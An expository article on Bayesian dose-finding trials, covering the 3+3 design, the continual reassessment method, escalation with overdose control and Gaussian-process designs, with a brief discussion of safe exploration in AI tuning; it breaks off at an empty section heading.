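# Overdose control in Bayesian dose-finding trials, and its use for tuning AI systems safely

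## Dose-finding trials and the problem of learning a limit by testing it

A dose-finding trial is an early clinical study in which doctors give a new drug to a small number of people, at several doses, to learn how much people can tolerate. In a Bayesian trial, statisticians start with a probability distribution over how toxic each dose is and update it as results arrive. Some of these trials add overdose control, a safety rule that bars any dose whose probability of being too toxic, given the results so far, is above a cutoff the investigators chose beforehand. The rule was developed in trials of cancer drugs. Engineers who tune AI systems sometimes face a similar problem, but it is not yet known how much of the method they can use.

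Investigators have to choose a setting, such as the dose of a drug. Raising it probably does some good and, past some point, too much harm, but nobody knows in advance how much of each to expect at a given setting. The only way to find out is to try settings, and each try is expensive and a bad one harms a real person. So investigators can't find the limit by going well past it and then coming back down. They can't stay far below it either, because the people they treat there get a dose too low to help them.

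### From the first cohort to a recommended dose

Most first trials of a drug in humans, known as phase I trials, enrol healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are usually too toxic for that. Their phase I trials instead enrol patients whose cancer has not responded to standard treatment, as Saxena, Rubens and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*. Such patients are rare and the trials are small. The median planned size was 30 patients among the oncology protocols reviewed in *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*.

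Before the first patient arrives, the team chooses a short list of doses, often about five, and defines what will count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect serious enough to count against a dose. In cancer trials this is usually an event of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), according to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, though each trial sets its own exceptions.

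Even with a written definition, deciding whether an event is a DLT is partly a matter of judgement. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours, in which the eleventh patient had the first DLT. The safety committee later reclassified the event as not dose-limiting because it had resolved within the day. Without the change, the trial would have ended by recommending a lower dose.

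The team must also fix the target toxicity rate, θ, which is the highest probability of a DLT it will accept. Burnett and colleagues put the usual figure at 20 to 33 per cent. Rates this high are accepted because the patients have few alternatives. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose probability of a DLT does not exceed θ.

The first cohort, typically three patients, gets a low dose that is probably safe, based on animal studies. In the rViscumin trial it was one per cent of the MTD in dogs. The doctors watch for DLTs over a set period, and then the team decides whether the next cohort should get a higher, lower or unchanged dose. A committee of clinicians and researchers can overrule the statistical method's recommendation. This process repeats until the patients run out or treating more of them would no longer change the estimate of the MTD. That estimate usually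 becomes the dose for phase II, where researchers test whether the drug works.

Benefit hardly appears in this loop. The classic design assumes that more of a cancer drug is better, so the best dose is the highest tolerable one. That assumption made sense for chemotherapy but makes less sense for newer drugs, and since 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration has pushed companies, through its Project Optimus, to look for the best dose rather than just the highest. Statisticians had already started working on this. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found 489 published designs that use toxicity, 199 of which also measure efficacy. In those 199 designs, the toxicity and efficacy curves are both unknown, and toxicity limits the search for benefit.

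### A counting rule, a curve and the trouble with a best guess

The 3+3 design is the oldest common way to choose the next dose, and it needs no statistics. Three patients get a dose. If none has a DLT, the next three get the next higher dose. If one has a DLT, three more patients get the same dose, and escalation resumes only if none of those three has a DLT. The trial ends if there are two or more DLTs among the three or six patients at one dose, and the dose below becomes the MTD. Riviere and colleagues cite a review of protocols from 2021 to 2024, 40 per cent of which still used the 3+3 design.

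Its weakness is easy to calculate. If the true probability of a DLT at some dose is p, the chance that the trial moves past that dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³,

where the first term is a clean first cohort and the second is one DLT followed by a clean cohort. Put in p = 0.4, well above any usual target, and the trial escalates anyway 31 per cent of the time. Put in p = 0.2, which most cancer trials would accept, and it stops 29 per cent of the time. The investigators never state a target rate, and each decision uses only the results at the current dose.

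The continual reassessment method (CRM), which dates from 1990, uses all the results. Statisticians assume a curve that links dose to the probability of a DLT, base the initial curve on clinicians' guesses, and refit it after every cohort. In the basic CRM, the next cohort gets the dose whose estimated DLT probability is closest to θ. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, cite many comparisons in which the CRM picks the right dose more often than 3+3 and treats more patients near it. They also warn that the closest-to-target rule may expose more patients to overdoses, a risk illustrated by a leukaemia trial.

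Lévy, Zohar and colleagues (2006), in *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, tested five daily doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface, with a target DLT probability of 33 per cent. Their starting guesses for the DLT probabilities at the five doses were 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 per cent. The first three patients took the lowest dose and none had a DLT. After the refit, the estimate for the highest dose fell from 50 to 11 per cent. That was still the closest of the five to 33, so under the rule the next three patients should have gone straight to the highest dose, twelve times the only dose given so far.

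The investigators refused on ethical grounds and gave 3 mg instead. One of the three patients there had a DLT, a dangerous rise in blood sugar with coma. The remaining twelve patients took 5 mg, and four of them had DLTs. By the end, as Wheeler and colleagues report, the estimate for the top dose was back up to 53 per cent. (No patient ever took that dose, so this figure too is an extrapolation along the curve.)

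The problem after the first cohort was mainly the decision rule, not the arithmetic. Three clean results at the lowest dose had lowered the whole curve, and the rule used only the curve's best estimate for each dose. It ignored how little can be learned from three patients about a dose twelve times higher. The rule also treats a dose ten points over the target as no worse than one ten points under it. Wheeler and colleagues mention a more cautious version, which takes the closest dose whose estimate is not above the target, and many trials forbid skipping untested doses. Both help, but a dose whose best estimate is just under the limit can still have close to an even chance of exceeding it.

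The final result of the leukaemia trial has the same problem in a milder form. Lévy and colleagues recommended 5 mg, with an estimated DLT probability of 36 per cent and a 95 per cent interval from 16 to 59 per cent. A rough calculation from that interval suggests that the true rate was slightly more likely than not to be above 33 per cent. In 1998, escalation with overdose control (EWOC) introduced a rule that uses this probability rather than the estimate alone.

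### Beliefs about a whole curve

To calculate such a probability, a statistician needs a full statement of uncertainty at every dose. Bayesian statistics supplies it in two steps. The prior is a probability distribution that describes what the team believes before it has any results. The posterior is the same distribution after Bayes' theorem has combined it with the results so far. Write π(d) for the true probability of a DLT at dose d. The excess probability of that dose is then

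Pr(π(d) > θ | data),

the posterior probability that its true toxicity is above the limit.

The CRM puts its prior on one or two numbers that fix the shape of the curve. If the real curve has some other shape, the estimates can mislead. A Gaussian process (GP) is a more flexible alternative that puts a probability distribution over whole curves. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives the standard account. The user supplies a mean function, which is a first guess at the curve, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated, normally more strongly for nearby points than for distant ones. After some observations, the GP gives a mean and a band of uncertainty at every point, narrow near the data and wide away from it.

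A GP can produce values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, so *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (Seno, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) models the log-odds of a DLT with the GP and converts the result to a probability. The paper also uses a kernel that varies slowly over the range of doses, so that most of the curves it allows rise with dose, as toxicity should.

A hypothetical trial has five doses and a target DLT rate of 30 per cent. Separate cohorts of three patients have taken doses 1, 2 and 3, and the only DLT was at dose 3. Nobody has tried doses 4 or 5. The table comes from a rough calculation with a prior of the kind that Seno and colleagues propose.

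| Dose | DLTs so far | Guess before the trial | Best estimate now | Excess probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 30% | 23% | 34% |
| 4 | untried | 48% | 41% | 70% |
| 5 | untried | 66% | 61% | 90% |

The results at the lower doses have also moved the estimates for doses 4 and 5, though by less than a rigid curve might have. The 95 per cent intervals are very wide, running from about 6 to 60 per cent at dose 3 and from 18 to 92 per cent at dose 5. Under the closest-to-target rule, dose 3 comes next, since its estimated toxicity is 23 per cent and the target is 30. But the last column shows about a one in three chance that dose 3 is already too toxic.

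Choosing the next dose also requires an acquisition function, a score that ranks the candidate doses by what the team can expect to gain from testing them. Frazier's main example is expected improvement, which tends to be high where the mean is high or the uncertainty is large. A team looking for a limit can use a simpler score, the probability of putting a dose on the wrong side of it. With the numbers above, dose 3 scores 34 per cent, dose 4 scores 30 per cent, and the other three score 10 per cent or less, so the next cohort would go to dose 3. Dose 4 is a close second even though it is probably too toxic, because the score measures only information and doesn't account for harm to patients. GP trial designs therefore restrict the choice to an admissible set of doses before applying the score.

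Bayesian optimisation fits a GP, maximises an acquisition function, tests the point that maximises it, and repeats. Machine-learning engineers widely use it to tune neural networks, where a bad test normally wastes computing time. Frazier's tutorial lists the possible burdens of a test as time, money and lost opportunity, and does not include injury in that list.

### What AI researchers mean by safe exploration

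When a test can cause injury, AI researchers call the problem safe exploration. In machine learning, exploration means taking actions that don't look best on current information in order to learn more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already observed that common exploration methods choose actions at random, or treat unfamiliar ones optimistically, and so do nothing to avoid danger. Programmers can hard-code a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This approach works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know them all.

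Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a system may perform poorly while it learns but must stay safe in every round of learning, not just at the end. A phase I trial team would recognise this requirement. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge for systems that learn by trial and error.

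In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask how anyone can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. If one action has unlimited upside, another has unlimited downside, and nothing tells them apart, no method does better than a guess. Every workable approach therefore needs some outside assumption. Liaw and Plaut assume that similar situations have similar outcomes and that doing nothing is always safe.

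Dose-finding trials also rely on assumptions, but unusually good ones. Animal studies give a starting dose that is probably safe. Toxicity rises with dose, so researchers know which direction is dangerous. Doctors see most DLTs within weeks, and the patients have agreed to a risk of up to one in three. Liaw and Plaut, by contrast, consider harms such as a fatal car crash, which no later good driving can make up for. A target rate of 30 per cent would make no sense for such harms.

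Some AI settings somewhat resemble a dose. One is steering strength, which is how strongly engineers add a chosen direction to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Increasing it may produce more of the wanted behaviour and, at some point, harmful output. No published study appears to have run a dose-finding design on such a setting, so whether the method would work there is still a matter of inference. That depends on whether harm rises with the setting, whether people reliably notice the harm when it happens, and whether it happens often enough to show up in a few dozen tests.

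## Setting the overdose limit

In the five-dose example above, there was a 34 per cent chance that dose 3 was too toxic. Whether the next cohort may take that dose depends on a cutoff that the investigators choose before the trial starts. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a way to choose it in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (1998), which introduced EWOC. Their cutoff is called the feasibility bound, α, and a common value is 0.25, which rules out dose 3.

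### From a curve to the next dose

EWOC starts from a logistic curve, a common choice for a probability that rises from near 0 to near 1. At dose d, the probability of a DLT is

π(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁d)).

The unknown numbers β₀ and β₁ fix the position and steepness of the curve, and β₁ must be positive so that toxicity rises with dose. Few doctors have an opinion about β₀. The design therefore rewrites the same curve in terms that doctors can discuss, as Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, explain. The new unknowns are γ, which is the MTD, and ρ₀, which is the probability of a DLT at the lowest dose, d₀. With logit(p) short for log(p/(1 − p)), the curve becomes a straight line that passes through ρ₀ at the lowest dose and θ at the MTD:

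logit π(d) = logit ρ₀ + (logit θ − logit ρ₀) × (d − d₀)/(γ − d₀).

An early EWOC trial tested the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil. Its lowest dose was 140 mg per square metre of body surface, and its target DLT rate was one third. If the MTD were 300 mg and the DLT probability at 140 mg were 8 per cent, the formula would give a DLT probability of 17 per cent at 220 mg, halfway between the two doses.

In the original version, the prior treats every MTD between the lowest and highest dose as equally likely, and every ρ₀ between 0 and θ. The first patient gets the lowest dose, and the trial stops if that patient has a DLT. After each later patient, Bayes' theorem gives a new posterior for the MTD, and the next dose is its α-quantile. In other words, the next patient gets the dose d for which

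Pr(γ < d | data) = α.

Because toxicity rises with dose, the MTD lies below d exactly when π(d) is above θ. So this is the excess probability again, set equal to α. When a trial has a fixed list of doses, the next patient gets the highest one whose excess probability is no more than α. (Some simulations take the listed dose nearest to the quantile instead, which can break the limit.)

Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, simulated a trial with the 5-fluorouracil settings, a top dose of 425 mg and α at 0.25. The first patient had no DLT, but this didn't change the posterior for the MTD, γ, because under this prior a result at the lowest dose gives information only about ρ₀. The second patient got 211 mg, a quarter of the way up the range. The next three got 243, 261 and 276 mg, in shrinking steps. The eighth patient got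 311 mg, above the simulation's true MTD of 300 mg. Patient 11 had the first DLT, at 336 mg, and the next dose fell to 320 mg.

A prior that keeps ρ₀ below θ assumes that the lowest dose is acceptable, so no number of DLTs at that dose can raise its excess probability above zero. The team needs a separate rule for stopping the trial if even the lowest dose is too toxic.

### The price of an overdose

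The quantile rule follows from a view about costs. Suppose that each milligram above the MTD costs 1 − α and each milligram below it costs α. Write H(d) for the excess probability of dose d, and imagine raising the planned dose by a tiny amount h. If the MTD lies below d, which has probability H(d), the cost goes up by (1 − α)h. Otherwise it goes down by αh. The expected change is

(1 − α)H(d)h − α(1 − H(d))h = (H(d) − α)h.

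The expected loss is smallest at the dose where H(d) equals α, because it falls as the dose rises toward that point and increases beyond it.

At α = 0.25, the penalty is 0.75 for each milligram too much and 0.25 for each milligram too little, so overdosing is penalized three times as heavily as underdosing. At α = 0.1, the ratio is nine to one. At α = 0.5, the penalties are equal, and the chosen dose is the median of the posterior. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that teams could use this ratio as a meaningful basis for choosing α.

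But EWOC's loss is measured in milligrams of overdose, not in patients injured. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) uses a set of test curves for its simulations. On one curve, the chance of a DLT rises from 33 per cent at the MTD to 84 per cent at the next dose, 50 mg higher. On another, the same 50 mg increase raises the chance from 31 to 36 per cent. The loss for a 50 mg overdose is the same in both cases. The loss also covers only the next patient, so it leaves out the value of what the team would learn from a dose.

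### What a few patients can show about one dose

The target θ is the toxicity rate the team accepts, and α is the probability it accepts that a dose's true rate exceeds θ. Neither is the chance that the next patient will have a DLT. A calculation for a single dose shows the difference.

Under a uniform prior, every DLT rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After y DLTs in n patients, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y. The excess probability, which is the posterior probability that the true rate is above θ, equals the chance of seeing y or fewer DLTs in n + 1 patients if the true rate were exactly θ. With θ = 0.33 and no DLTs in three patients, it is 0.67⁴, or 0.20. With one DLT in six patients, it is 0.67⁷ + 7 × 0.33 × 0.67⁶, or 0.27.

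| DLTs so far | Chance that the next patient has a DLT | Excess probability | At a cutoff of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 20% | 0.20 | allowed |
| 1 of 3 | 40% | 0.60 | barred |
| 1 of 6 | 25% | 0.27 | barred |
| 1 of 7 | 22% | 0.20 | allowed |
| 2 of 10 | 25% | 0.24 | allowed |

After one DLT in six patients, the next patient's chance of a DLT is 25 per cent, below the target of 33 per cent, but the rule bars the dose. After two DLTs in ten patients, the chance is also 25 per cent, but the rule allows the dose because an estimate from ten patients is less uncertain than one from six. The 3+3 design, by contrast, moves up to the next dose after one DLT in six patients.

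The chance of harm can also differ greatly between doses with the same excess probability. If a dose's true DLT rate is 5 per cent with probability 0.9 and 95 per cent with probability 0.1, its excess probability is 0.1 and the next patient has a 14 per cent chance of a DLT. If the two possible rates are instead 30 and 35 per cent, the excess probability is still 0.1, but the chance of a DLT is about 30 per cent. The cutoff restricts only the probability that a dose exceeds the limit, not the size of the excess. Tighiouart and Rogatko also note that a team chooses α and θ independently, and that setting α above θ does not mean that patients will have DLTs at a rate above θ.

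The prior matters with so few patients. The barred result of one DLT in six patients is so close to the cutoff that a prior worth one extra patient without a DLT would lower the excess probability to 0.20. Before any data, the uniform prior puts that probability at 0.67, which would bar every untried dose forever. A trial can only move to a higher dose if the model links the doses, so that clean results at one dose count in favour of the next. EWOC links them with a logistic curve, and a GP can link them more loosely. The limit itself also matters. For a harm with a limit of 1 in 1,000, meeting the same cutoff would take nearly 1,400 clean results rather than three.

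### What the bound guarantees

EWOC keeps the expected share of patients who get a dose above the MTD at or below α (Dinart, Fraisse and colleagues, 2020, *GUIP1*), because each patient after the first gets a dose that, on the data at that moment, has at most an α chance of being above the MTD. The expected number of overdosed patients is the sum of those chances. With α fixed at 0.25, it is just under 10 in a trial of 40. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite a proof, for a one-parameter version of the model, that no other sequence of doses within the same bound has a smaller expected amount of underdosing.

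This expectation, however, is an average over all the drugs that the prior considers possible. If the drug in the trial is more toxic than most of them, far more than a quarter of the patients may get too much. Wheeler and colleagues showed this in 2017 by simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients on each of ten dose-toxicity curves. On two of the curves the lowest dose was the MTD, so every patient given a higher dose got too much. With α at 0.25, EWOC gave higher doses to 34 per cent of patients on one of these curves and 60 per cent on the other. The overdoses on the second curve were often mild, and the rule did not cause all of the overdosing, because the simulations rounded to the nearest dose. EWOC still did better on these two curves than the other designs in the comparison.

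The guarantee also depends on the model, and can fail if the model omits something that affects toxicity. Tighiouart and Rogatko report a trial of naptumomab estafenatox, a protein that directs the immune system at tumours. The target DLT rate was 20 per cent, and the model adjusted each patient's dose for the level of an antibody that might neutralise the drug. The trial began with lung cancer patients, and the investigators later admitted patients with kidney and pancreatic cancer. Six of the 39 patients had DLTs, a rate of 15 per cent, which is below the target. However, four of those six were among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, a rate of 36 per cent, while only two of the other 28 patients had one. The model had no term for the type of cancer, so it estimated how much kidney cancer patients could tolerate from the results of lung cancer patients, and its posterior probabilities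 couldn't reflect any difference between them. With numbers this small, the difference may be partly chance, and the 95 per cent interval for the effect of cancer type included zero.

The bound also does not apply to the dose that the trial finally recommends. If the team recommends the next dose EWOC would give, with α still at 0.25, that dose tends to be too low. The posterior median tends to be too high, and may be well above any dose a patient has taken. Wheeler and colleagues found both biases and advise against using the median after a trial with a fixed α.

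### Raising the bound as results arrive

Many teams avoid this choice by letting α rise during the trial. Early on, the MTD is very uncertain, and a low α protects patients from a very large overdose. Later, the posterior is narrower, so a dose that turns out to be too high is unlikely to be much too high. Once α reaches 0.5, patients get the median estimate of the MTD, which is also the dose the trial would recommend if it ended then.

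Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the cancer drug R115777 that raised α from 0.3 to 0.5 in small steps. After 33 patients, the next dose would have been 328 mg, but the 95 per cent interval for the MTD ran from about 160 to 536 mg, so the posterior can still be wide late in a trial.

A rising α also weakens the guarantee. The naptumomab trial kept α at 0.25 for nine patients, then raised it by 0.05 per patient until it reached 0.5. Summing each patient's chance of overdose in a 40-patient trial on that schedule gives an expected total of about 17 overdosed patients, compared with about 10 at a fixed α of 0.25.

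Raising α during a trial can also cause the dose to rise right after a patient has a DLT. Statisticians call a design coherent if it never raises the dose right after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it right after a patient has none. EWOC with a fixed α is coherent because a DLT at a given dose is more probable if the MTD is low than if it is high, so seeing one shifts the posterior towards lower MTDs, and no quantile rises. But if α increases at the same time, the next dose is based on a higher quantile of the shifted posterior, and it may be higher than the dose that caused the DLT.

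Wheeler proved that in almost any EWOC trial, a large enough increase in α will raise the next dose even after a DLT, then measured how large the increase has to be. In the simulated 5-fluorouracil trial, with α at 0.25, a DLT in the second patient would have lowered the posterior so much that only a jump to 0.50 could have raised the next dose. By patient 20, a rise to 0.32 would have been enough, and by patient 40, a rise to 0.29. As data build up, one more DLT moves the posterior less. A strong prior has the same effect from the start. In simulations with such priors, an average α of 0.30 was enough by the tenth patient. Real trials have raised α in steps of 0.05.

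In practice such increases seem to be rare. Wheeler and colleagues counted them on their ten curves, using the schedule from the naptumomab trial. When doses could take any value in the range, between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent of the increases in α led to a higher dose straight after a DLT, usually by a few milligrams. With six fixed doses this almost never happened, but when it did, the dose jumped by 50 mg. Such a jump is hard to defend to a safety committee, and preventing it has little downside.

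The simplest repair is to raise α only after a patient without a DLT. Wheeler and colleagues also propose a toxicity-dependent bound. After n patients and y DLTs, with none in the first patient, the next bound is

α = min{0.5, α_min + (0.5 − α_min)(n − 1 − y)/S},

where α_min is the starting value and S is the number of patients without a DLT, after the first, that it takes to reach 0.5. For 40 patients and a target of one third, they set S at about 12.7, so that α reaches 0.5 around halfway through the trial on average. A DLT leaves α where it was, so the next dose cannot rise. An alternative that they cite, from Bartroff and Lai, lets α rise on schedule but forbids any dose above the last one after a DLT.

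With six fixed doses, the designs with a rising α, repaired or not, had an accuracy index of at least 0.90 out of 1 on five of the ten curves, compared with three for EWOC with a fixed α. EWOC with a fixed α also gave the fewest DLTs, and it treated the smallest share of patients at the MTD on the eight curves where the MTD was not the lowest dose.

### EWOC against other designs

Simulation studies disagree about whether EWOC overdoses fewer patients than the CRM, even though the CRM has no overdose rule in its basic form. Simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih, summarised by Tighiouart and Rogatko, found that EWOC overdosed fewer patients, with both fixed and rising α. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) found that EWOC overdosed more. It compared eleven designs with a target DLT rate of 20 per cent, using 21 to 24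 patients per trial for both EWOC and the CRM.

| True curve | Patients above the MTD, EWOC | Patients above the MTD, CRM | Trials recommending too high a dose, EWOC | Trials recommending too high a dose, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12% | 9% | 20% | 3% |
| Log-logistic | 30% | 15% | 33% | 8% |
| Linear | 36% | 16% | 51% | 22% |

The details of the designs probably explain much of the conflict. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a cautious CRM, which typically picks the closest dose below the target and does not skip untested doses. Their EWOC program takes as inputs α and an increment by which α may rise. Both EWOC and the CRM have many versions, and a cautious version of one can easily be safer than an aggressive version of the other. A team therefore has to simulate the version it plans to run, rather than assume that a trial is safe because it uses EWOC.

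The evidence against accelerated titration is more consistent. This design gives each dose to a single patient until a side effect triggers a switch to 3+3. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated a version that switches at the first DLT, and it put 43 to 49 per cent of patients above the MTD, more than EWOC did on every curve.

In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration rejected an EWOC protocol for the cancer drug OVI-117. It instead required a more cautious version of accelerated titration, which switches at the first grade 2 side effect. It also told the investigators not to raise the dose if a third or more of the patients at a level had DLTs, even if the model recommended it. The decision prompted Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) to compare the two designs in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*. (Rogatko is one of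 EWOC's inventors.) They simulated 1,000 trials in each of nine scenarios, with a target of 33 per cent, α at 0.25 and 30 patients per EWOC trial.

In every scenario, EWOC gave more patients a dose within 15 per cent of the true MTD than accelerated titration did. The title's claim that EWOC is safer needs qualifying, because on average 23 per cent of patients had DLTs under accelerated titration, while the rate under EWOC was usually a little below its 33 per cent target. Accelerated titration did much worse only when its starting dose was already the MTD, and then DLT rates came close to 50 per cent. The simulation made this case harsher by assuming that the first patient never had a DLT, so the second patient always received a dose above the MTD. Under EWOC, DLT rates sometimes exceeded the target when the true curve was flatter than the model assumed.

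Few trials have used EWOC. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review in which only three of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 used it, and a later count of 17 trials that used it between 2001 and 2013.

### The rule in a lung cancer trial

Burnett and colleagues describe a trial, led by Nishio, of ceritinib, a drug for lung cancers with a rearranged ALK gene. The investigators gave each new patient the largest dose with less than a 25 per cent probability that the DLT risk exceeded 33 per cent. Three patients took 300 mg, six took 450 mg, four took 600 mg and six took 750 mg. One patient at 600 mg and one at 750 mg had DLTs. The investigators chose 750 mg as the MTD, with a 7.3 per cent probability that its DLT risk exceeded 33 per cent.

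That is the one-in-six result from the table above, where the excess probability was 27 per cent and the rule barred the dose. The difference comes from the prior and from the 13 patients at lower doses, only one of whom had a DLT. With the doses linked through a curve, 750 mg passed easily. Linking them is a great advantage if the curve is about right, but it also means that most of the reassurance about 750 mg did not come from the six people who took it.

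Doctors later moved away from 750 mg. The ASCEND-8 trial compared that dose, taken on an empty stomach, with lower doses taken with food. *Targeted Therapy in Advanced and Metastatic Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that tumours shrank in 72 to 78 per cent of patients in all three arms. Stomach and bowel side effects were least common at 450 mg, though about 76 per cent of patients on that dose still had them. The Food and Drug Administration then approved 450 mg with food, as *Targeting ALK Rearrangements in NSCLC* reports. This doesn't prove that 750 mg was above the MTD, because food increases the absorption of ceritinib, and 450 mg with a meal may deliver more of the drug than the same dose on an empty stomach. But the overdose rule could not have found the better regimen, because it only tested for DLTs at a series of doses. The improvement came from taking the drug with food and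 from fewer side effects of a kind that patients often live with for months.

### Dropping the fixed curve

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, so one response is to assume less about the curve. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) keeps the EWOC rule but replaces the logistic curve with a sum of 200 small decision trees. Each tree is a step function of the dose, and together they can approximate almost any shape. One version requires every tree to rise with dose. The other fits the trees without this constraint and then adjusts the result to the nearest curve that never falls.

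The design also uses a toxicity score instead of a yes-or-no DLT. A score at or above a threshold η counts as a DLT. If f(d) is the average score at dose d and σ is the spread between patients, the probability of a DLT is Φ((f(d) − η)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each posterior draw of f and σ implies an MTD, and EWOC uses the α-quantile of these MTDs. Lee set the target DLT rate at 10 per cent and α at 0.05, which penalises overdosing 19 times as heavily as underdosing.

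The simulations ran 100 trials of 45 patients on each of seven curves and compared the trees with three simpler models. On an exponential curve, trials that assumed a straight line had an average of 5.7 DLTs and ended an average of 10 per cent away from the true MTD. With the adjusted trees, the averages were 0.7 DLTs and 1 per cent. When the true curve was a straight line, the straight-line model had the smallest error, 1.2 per cent compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the trees.

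The worst errors might have been larger if the protocol had not limited the dose. Trials started at dose 6, and the dose could rise by at most 3.5 after each group of three patients, so no trial could end above 55. The true MTD was 50, so the overshoot could not exceed 10 per cent. The straight-line model's average error was exactly 10 per cent on four of the seven curves, which means that its trials ran into this ceiling. The scores were also very precise, with a spread of 0.1 around a threshold of 3, and each one gave far more information than a yes or no. The trees stayed ahead on several curves when the spread was doubled, but even those scores were much less noisy than the data most doctors get.

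The protocol in these simulations also never lowered the dose, so the overdose rule could only limit increases. If new results pushed the current dose over the cutoff, the next patients still got that dose, and the trial stopped early only after five DLTs. Lee proves that the posterior converges on the true MTD as patients accumulate, but the proof requires a trial to keep sampling every part of the dose range, which a trial that never lowers the dose cannot do.

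## Choosing the next dose inside the limit

Under EWOC, once a team has fixed α, the next patient gets the highest admissible dose. In GP designs, an acquisition function chooses among all the admissible doses, so the next dose need not be the highest. These designs also often use a much looser safety test than EWOC's.

Statisticians first choose a prior for the toxicity curve and use a simple counting rule to assign doses to the first few cohorts. After each later cohort, they update the posterior, work out which doses are admissible, score those doses and give the next cohort the one with the highest score. They repeat this until the trial runs out of patients or a stopping rule applies, then use a separate rule to choose the dose to recommend.

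### A prior over toxicity curves

Takahashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Bayesian optimization for estimating the maximum tolerated dose*, introduced this kind of loop to phase I trials. Their model for the probability of a DLT is

logit π(d) = f(d), where f is a GP with mean m(d) and kernel k(d, d′) = σ² exp(−(d − d′)² / 2ℓ²).

Seno and colleagues use the same model. Here d is a position on a scale, not an amount in milligrams, so five doses are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. σ sets how far the curve can move from the first guess, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between doses falls with distance.

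The mean function needs a guess of the DLT rate at every dose. Clinicians can rarely supply all of these, so Seno and colleagues ask them only about the lowest and highest doses. With a target of 30 per cent and no other information, the default is a 10 per cent chance that the lowest dose has a DLT rate of 35 per cent or more, and a 10 per cent chance that the highest has a rate of 25 per cent or less. These two statements and a value for σ determine the guesses at the ends, and straight lines on the log-odds scale give the guesses in between. If the team thinks that dose 3 is the MTD, the guess for that dose becomes 30 per cent, which gives the guesses of 9, 17, 30, 48 and 66 per cent in the five-dose example above.

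The model allows toxicity to fall as the dose increases, but rising curves are much more probable because the mean rises and a long length-scale makes the whole curve shift up or down together. Both designs set the length-scale ℓ to the full width of the dose range. With five doses, neighbouring values of f then have a correlation of 0.97, and the values at the two ends have a correlation of 0.61. With the guesses from the example and σ set at 1.35, a value that Seno and colleagues use in an illustration, the chance that toxicity rises from one dose to the next is about 99 per cent at each step. If ℓ were a quarter of the range, that chance would be about 73 per cent, and many of the curves would have implausible dips.

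Takahashi and Suzuki tried keeping only sampled curves that never fall, but this brought no general improvement. The restriction pushed the estimates down at low doses and up at high ones, which skewed a posterior whose average curve was already rising.

Each patient either has a DLT or does not, so the exact formulas for a GP with normally distributed noise don't apply. Both designs instead draw many random curves from the posterior and take the excess probability of a dose to be the share of those curves that lie above θ at that dose. Takahashi and Suzuki also tested the shortcut of treating the outcomes as normally distributed and found that it tended to recommend doses above the MTD.

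Doses can also be linked flexibly without a GP. In *Shared Keyboard*, Zhao, Shi and Xu (2026) give each dose its own beta distribution, like the one in the single-dose calculation above, but also count results at nearby doses at a reduced weight. They deliberately give extra weight to toxicities seen at higher doses during escalation.

### A first stage without the model

After three patients, the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior, so both GP designs start with a counting rule and add the model later.

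In Takahashi and Suzuki's start-up phase, the first cohort gets the lowest dose, and the trial moves up one level after each cohort without a DLT. After the first DLT, the next cohort repeats the dose. The phase ends once two patients have had DLTs or the trial has reached the highest dose. Seno and colleagues end their first stage at the same point, but choose its doses with the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which compares the observed DLT rate at the current dose with two fixed boundaries. At a target of 30 per cent, after the first three patients at a dose, the trial moves up if none has had a DLT, stays at that dose if one has, and moves down if two or three have.

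The team does not use the GP's overdose test at this stage, so starting low and raising the dose one step at a time protects the first several cohorts. The team also uses the early results twice, first to decide where to centre the prior, for example on the dose that BOIN would give next, and then as data for the posterior. With so few patients, this could make the posterior narrower than the evidence justifies.

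### Aiming at the target rate

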